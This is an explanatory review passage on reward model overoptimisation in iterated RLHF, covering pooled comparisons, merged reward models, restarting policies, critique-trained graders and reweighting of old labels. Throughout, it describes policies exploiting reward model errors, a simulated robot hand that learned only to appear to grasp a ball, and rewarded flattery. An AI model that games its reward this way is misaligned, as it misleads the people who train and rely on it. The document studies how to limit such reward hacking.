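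Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict the value of refreshing. If a team covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. In units of β × d, the second round adds 0.69, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. They assumed that each round continues from the previous policy and that earlier mistakes do no lasting harm, and left both assumptions for others to test.

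### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. They then trained a new reward model, always from the same checkpoint, and ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty's weight was 0.0001, a two-hundredth of InstructGPT's, so it did little to stop the policy from overoptimising.

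The experiments varied three choices: which comparisons to train on, how to use the old reward models, and where to start the policy. Each setup ran for four rounds with eight random seeds, except one that used four seeds.

The most successful setup pooled all the comparisons and restarted the policy from the SFT model every round. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed each round. The gold score fell below zero in the first round once the divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains shrank from round to round and flattened after about the third. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts shrinking gains, but it describes a policy that continues training from where the previous round ended, so the match may be a coincidence.

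Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, and average scores partly hid it. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and in every round the gap between them widened again at high divergence. A few badly overrated answers could therefore still distort the policy's training.

### Pooling or replacing the comparisons

By the fourth round, a team has four sets of 1,000 comparisons. It can train the reward model on all 4,000, on the newest 1,000, or on 1,000 sampled equally from the four sets. Wolf and colleagues tried each option, restarting the policy every round. Training on all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round. The mixed sample did slightly better than the newest set.

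These results help separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its age. The mixed sample and the newest set are the same size, so the small difference between them comes only from the sample's older comparisons. The pool has the same mixture as the sample but four times as much data, and it did clearly better. Old comparisons therefore seem to have helped mainly by making the dataset larger. Wolf and colleagues didn't test 4,000 new comparisons against the pool, so a team that can pay for that many might do just as well without the old ones.

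Most teams can reuse their old labels for free, and the only drawback is that reward model training takes longer with each round. Pooling old and new labels also did no harm in Meta's work on character chatbots, where reward models kept their accuracy on old batches as new ones arrived.

How much a larger pool is worth depends on how much data a team already has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true quality that any method can get from M comparisons:

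gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit, so increasing K can't raise it when there are few comparisons, and adding comparisons can't raise it when K is small.

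When the number of comparisons is the limit, the ceiling rises very slowly as more are added. With p at 0.1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises it by 12%, while going from 100,000 to 400,000 raises it by only 7% and requires a hundred times as many extra labels.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach by picking the best of many answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The gains therefore slow down sharply, but the first two fits are too close to tell which curve that proxy follows.

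The theory also suggests a divergence budget of about log(pM), which is 9.2 for 100,000 comparisons. A team running PPO can't use that number directly, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-N for a similar improvement.

All of these comparisons used answers from one fixed model, and the theory assumes the team chooses its pairs without looking at any results. In a refresh, the team collects pairs from a policy that has already learned from the earlier labels. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work. Their result is a reason not to keep buying labels on an old model's answers, but they don't estimate the value of labels on a new model's answers.

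### Merging old reward models

A team could keep each round's reward model and combine them instead of pooling the data. Wolf and colleagues tested three ways to do this: averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters to make a single model. If three reward models give an answer scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.3, the average is 1.37 and the lowest is 0.3. Taking the lowest score makes it hard for a policy to get a high reward from an error that only one or two of the models make.

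With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the parameters worked about as well as using the newest model alone, and pooling the data still worked better. With 160 million parameters, using the average score or the lowest score worked much better than it had at the smaller size, and both came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, and two are too few to establish a trend, so it remains open whether merging would catch up with pooling in larger models.

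Merging would be most useful to a company that has deleted its old comparisons, perhaps for privacy reasons, but kept the reward models. Its main drawback is the compute needed to run every old model on every answer during training. Averaging the models' parameters avoids this, and in these experiments it worked about as well as averaging their scores.

### Restarting or continuing

A team can start each round from the SFT model, from the policy it trained last, or from somewhere in between. Wolf and colleagues set the point in between by

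new start = (1 − η) × old start + η × trained policy

where the calculation applies to each of the model's parameters. When η is 1, the team simply continues from the last policy.

Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust option. In the fairest test, where restarting and continuing both used the mixed sample of comparisons, policies that restarted improved every round, while those that continued overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Prolonged training had also made their answers less varied, which left few distinct answers for reinforcement learning to select from. Starting between the SFT model and the previous round's policy gave steady improvement on average, especially with the larger reward model, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

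This was a hard test for continuing from the previous round's policy. Each round ran for all 6,000 steps, even if the gold score had peaked long before, and the next round started from the resulting policy. Stopping each round near the peak would give the next one a better starting point, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart. Their result shows that new data can't easily repair a damaged policy, but it doesn't show that continuing from a sound one is a mistake.

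Restarting repeats work, which Anthropic accepted for its weekly policies in 2022. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), by the Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, describes a much larger project that restarts at an earlier stage. Its agent has 397 billion parameters and operates a computer using screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions. The developers refresh the data but start every SFT run from the same checkpoint, taken before any fine-tuning on demonstrations.

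The team begins with the tasks that the current model fails. Updated teacher models produce new demonstrations for those tasks, people record more examples, and the team collects extra data in weak areas. Improvements then reach the next model through selected data rather than through what the team calls "inherited optimization drift".

The developers also reselect the reinforcement learning tasks in each iteration. The new SFT model attempts each task eight times, and the team keeps the tasks where it succeeds at least once but not every time, because identical scores provide no training signal. A task that the model solves half the time has a 99% chance of passing this filter, while one that it solves 5% of the time has only a 34% chance. A single selection therefore discards many hard tasks that the model could have started to learn, although they can be selected in the next iteration.

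The resulting agent scores 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop tasks, compared with 73.3 for Qwen3.7. The developers warn that their progress is not a controlled result, because the teachers, data and tasks all changed between runs. Programs checked the outcome of each task, so there was no learned reward model to go out of date. *Qwen-CUA* shows that restarting is practical at a large scale, but not how much restarting contributed to the agent's performance.

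### Written feedback from an expert

A written critique gives reasons, which a preference label does not, so a team might need fewer critiques than labels to update a reward model. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using a strong model in place of a human expert. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. For each answer, the expert model wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100.

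Training directly on up to roughly 100,000 of the expert's scores raised the average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Ye and Benton aim to recover this gain with fewer expert judgments. During training, a grader model scores the answers in place of the expert. It starts as a copy of the model being trained, and the team updates it with the expert's feedback on the latest answers.

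| How the team renewed the grader | Qwen3-8B, gap recovered | Haiku 4.5, gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No renewal | 8% | 39% |
| New rubric in the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, smaller batches | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

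For the rubrics, the expert model compared its own critiques with the grader's and wrote scoring instructions to bring the two closer. The team generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time and kept the three that agreed best with the expert. The first new rubric helped Qwen3-8B, but later ones added little. For Haiku 4.5, rubrics did no better than the original prompt. Showing the grader a few complete examples of the expert's work was also mostly ineffective.

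Ye and Benton's explanation is that once a policy has optimised against a grader, changing the prompt has only a limited effect on the grader's judgment. After renewal, the grader usually agreed with the expert less than it had at the start. In later rounds, it also gave most stories nearly the maximum score, so it could barely rank them.

Fine-tuning changes the grader's parameters instead of its instructions. The grader learned to write a critique like the expert's and then give a score. The first batch of critiques needs to be large, because fine-tuning on a small number made Qwen3-8B's agreement with the expert worse before it got better. The smallest setup that worked used 3,000 critiques initially and 1,500 more for each renewal. A grader trained on the same amount of data, but without the expert's scores, recovered just as much of the gap.

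Learning from scores alone did much worse. When the reward model was trained to predict the expert's score, with as much data as the most expensive critique setup, the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps of every renewal. Each renewal sharply improved the reward model's agreement with the expert, but the improvement soon disappeared. A score doesn't include the reasons a story is weak, so a reward model can learn to predict it from surface features that a policy can easily imitate.

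Some of the difference could come from the critique-trained grader's extra reasoning rather than the richer feedback it learned from. That grader writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, while the reward model gives a score immediately. To separate the two effects, Ye and Benton could have trained a grader that reasons first but learns only from scores.

They also tried to choose the most informative answers for the expert to review, either those where the grader's scores varied most or those where it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method improved a prompted grader more than random selection did, so random selection seems good enough here.

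The timing of renewals mattered less for the fine-tuned graders than for the prompted ones. With the prompted graders, the team had to check for overoptimisation every 50 steps, with 100 expert judgments each time, and these checks used up much of the budget. The fine-tuned graders worked with renewals at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps.

Their main runs continued from the latest policy and, in the best setups, still recovered the whole gap, unlike the continued policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. In a separate test, the team trained Qwen3-8B from the beginning against graders from different rounds. Training recovered the whole gap with graders from the second and third rounds, but not with a grader trained only on the starting model's stories. Restarting and continuing both worked when the grader had been trained on later answers and the policy wasn't already damaged, so the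 grader seems to matter more than the starting point.

Ye and Benton ran only one or two seeds of each method, on two tasks. The approach saves expert time but is still expensive. If a person needed 15 minutes for each critique, the first 4,500 would take 1,125 hours.

### Reweighting old comparisons

In the method from the first section, Ackermann and colleagues refresh the reward model without any new judgments by reweighting the old comparisons to suit the current policy. If π₁ is the SFT model, π is the current policy, and a pair consists of a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B to prompt x, its weight is

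w = [ π(A|x) × π(B|x) ] / [ π₁(A|x) × π₁(B|x) ]

A pair whose answers are each twice as likely as before would count four times as much. With unlimited data and exact weights, the retrained reward model would be as accurate on the new answers as if it had been trained on human labels for them.

Small changes in token probabilities multiply into large changes in the probability of a long answer. If every token in two 50-token answers becomes 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. One such pair could outweigh thousands of others, so Ackermann and colleagues cap the weight at 10 and then raise the result to the power of 0.001.

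The method raised win rates for every model they tried. The table leaves out the one-billion-parameter summarisation result reported earlier.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | With retraining, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat, Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
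| Short chat, Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Each figure comes from a single seed, and the gains in chat are small. In a longer run on summaries, the win rate rose from 68.6% after two stages to 74.4% after four, but only to 74.9% after five. Retraining takes little extra time. Three stages took 653 minutes in total, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. Retraining more often made the results worse, probably because the value network starts again each time and gives poor estimates until it has trained enough.

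The weights themselves probably did not produce these gains, because raising them to the power of 0.001 removes most of the differences between them. The pair with a raw weight of 13,800 ends up with a weight of 1.01, and a pair that has become extremely unlikely under the policy, with a raw weight of e⁻²⁰⁰, still has a weight of 0.82. Training with such similar weights is close to training on the original data again.

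Much of the improvement came from moving the reference model (see the first section). The rest could come from the weights or simply from replacing the reward model. A newly trained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has exploited the old one's errors has to find new ones to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues don't report a run in which they retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would settle the question. Their small two-dimensional demonstration used the full weights and worked well, so the principle is sound, but it is difficult to apply to long answers.

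The method also requires the probability that the original model gave each answer in the data. A company with comparisons from several generations of models would have to keep all those models or record these probabilities when it collects the answers.

### When people change their minds

The full weight formula has the probability of the prompt and the probability that the judge prefers A to B in both its numerator and denominator. Ackermann and colleagues can cancel these terms to get the shorter formula only because the prompts and the judge stay the same throughout.

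On a real product, neither stays the same. If people's preferences change, the weight must also be multiplied by the new probability of preferring A divided by the old one. In the earlier emoji example, where the probability of preferring the emoji reply falls from 70% to 30%, an old pair in which that reply won should count 0.43 times as much as before, and one in which it lost should count 2.33 times as much. But a team needs the new 30% figure to calculate these factors, and it has to ask people to get it.

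The other experiments also assume that labelling standards stay fixed. Wolf and colleagues used one gold model and the same instructions in every round, so first-round labels were as correct as fourth-round ones, which is the most favourable case for pooling. If users' standards had changed after the third round, three quarters of the pool would reflect the old ones, and the newest 1,000 comparisons alone might have trained a better reward model than the full pool. Ye and Benton's expert varied by 4 or 5 points when it rescored the same answer, but its instructions never changed.

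Aouad and colleagues also ran their experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's choice, and the gains still grew in much the same way. Random errors tend to cancel out as the data grow, so random noise can't stand in for a real change in users' preferences. When a whole group of users comes to want shorter answers, the outdated labels all err in the same direction, and collecting more of them makes the reward model more confident in its errors.

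None of these studies simulated such a change, although doing so would need no human labels. Researchers could switch to a different gold model after the second round, or start subtracting points for length, and then compare pooling with replacing. They could also test a compromise that gradually reduces the weight of older comparisons.

Simulations also treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball. If a gold model's scores favored flattery as much as some ChatGPT users did, a simulation would record more flattery as an improvement.

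Before pooling old and new data, a team can check whether its old labels still hold by having current annotators relabel a few hundred old pairs. With 400 pairs and agreement of around 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points or more would usually show. If the annotators agree with the old labels about as often as they agree with each other, the old data are probably safe to keep. If they agree much less, the team should find out which kinds of pairs have changed and relabel or remove only those pairs.
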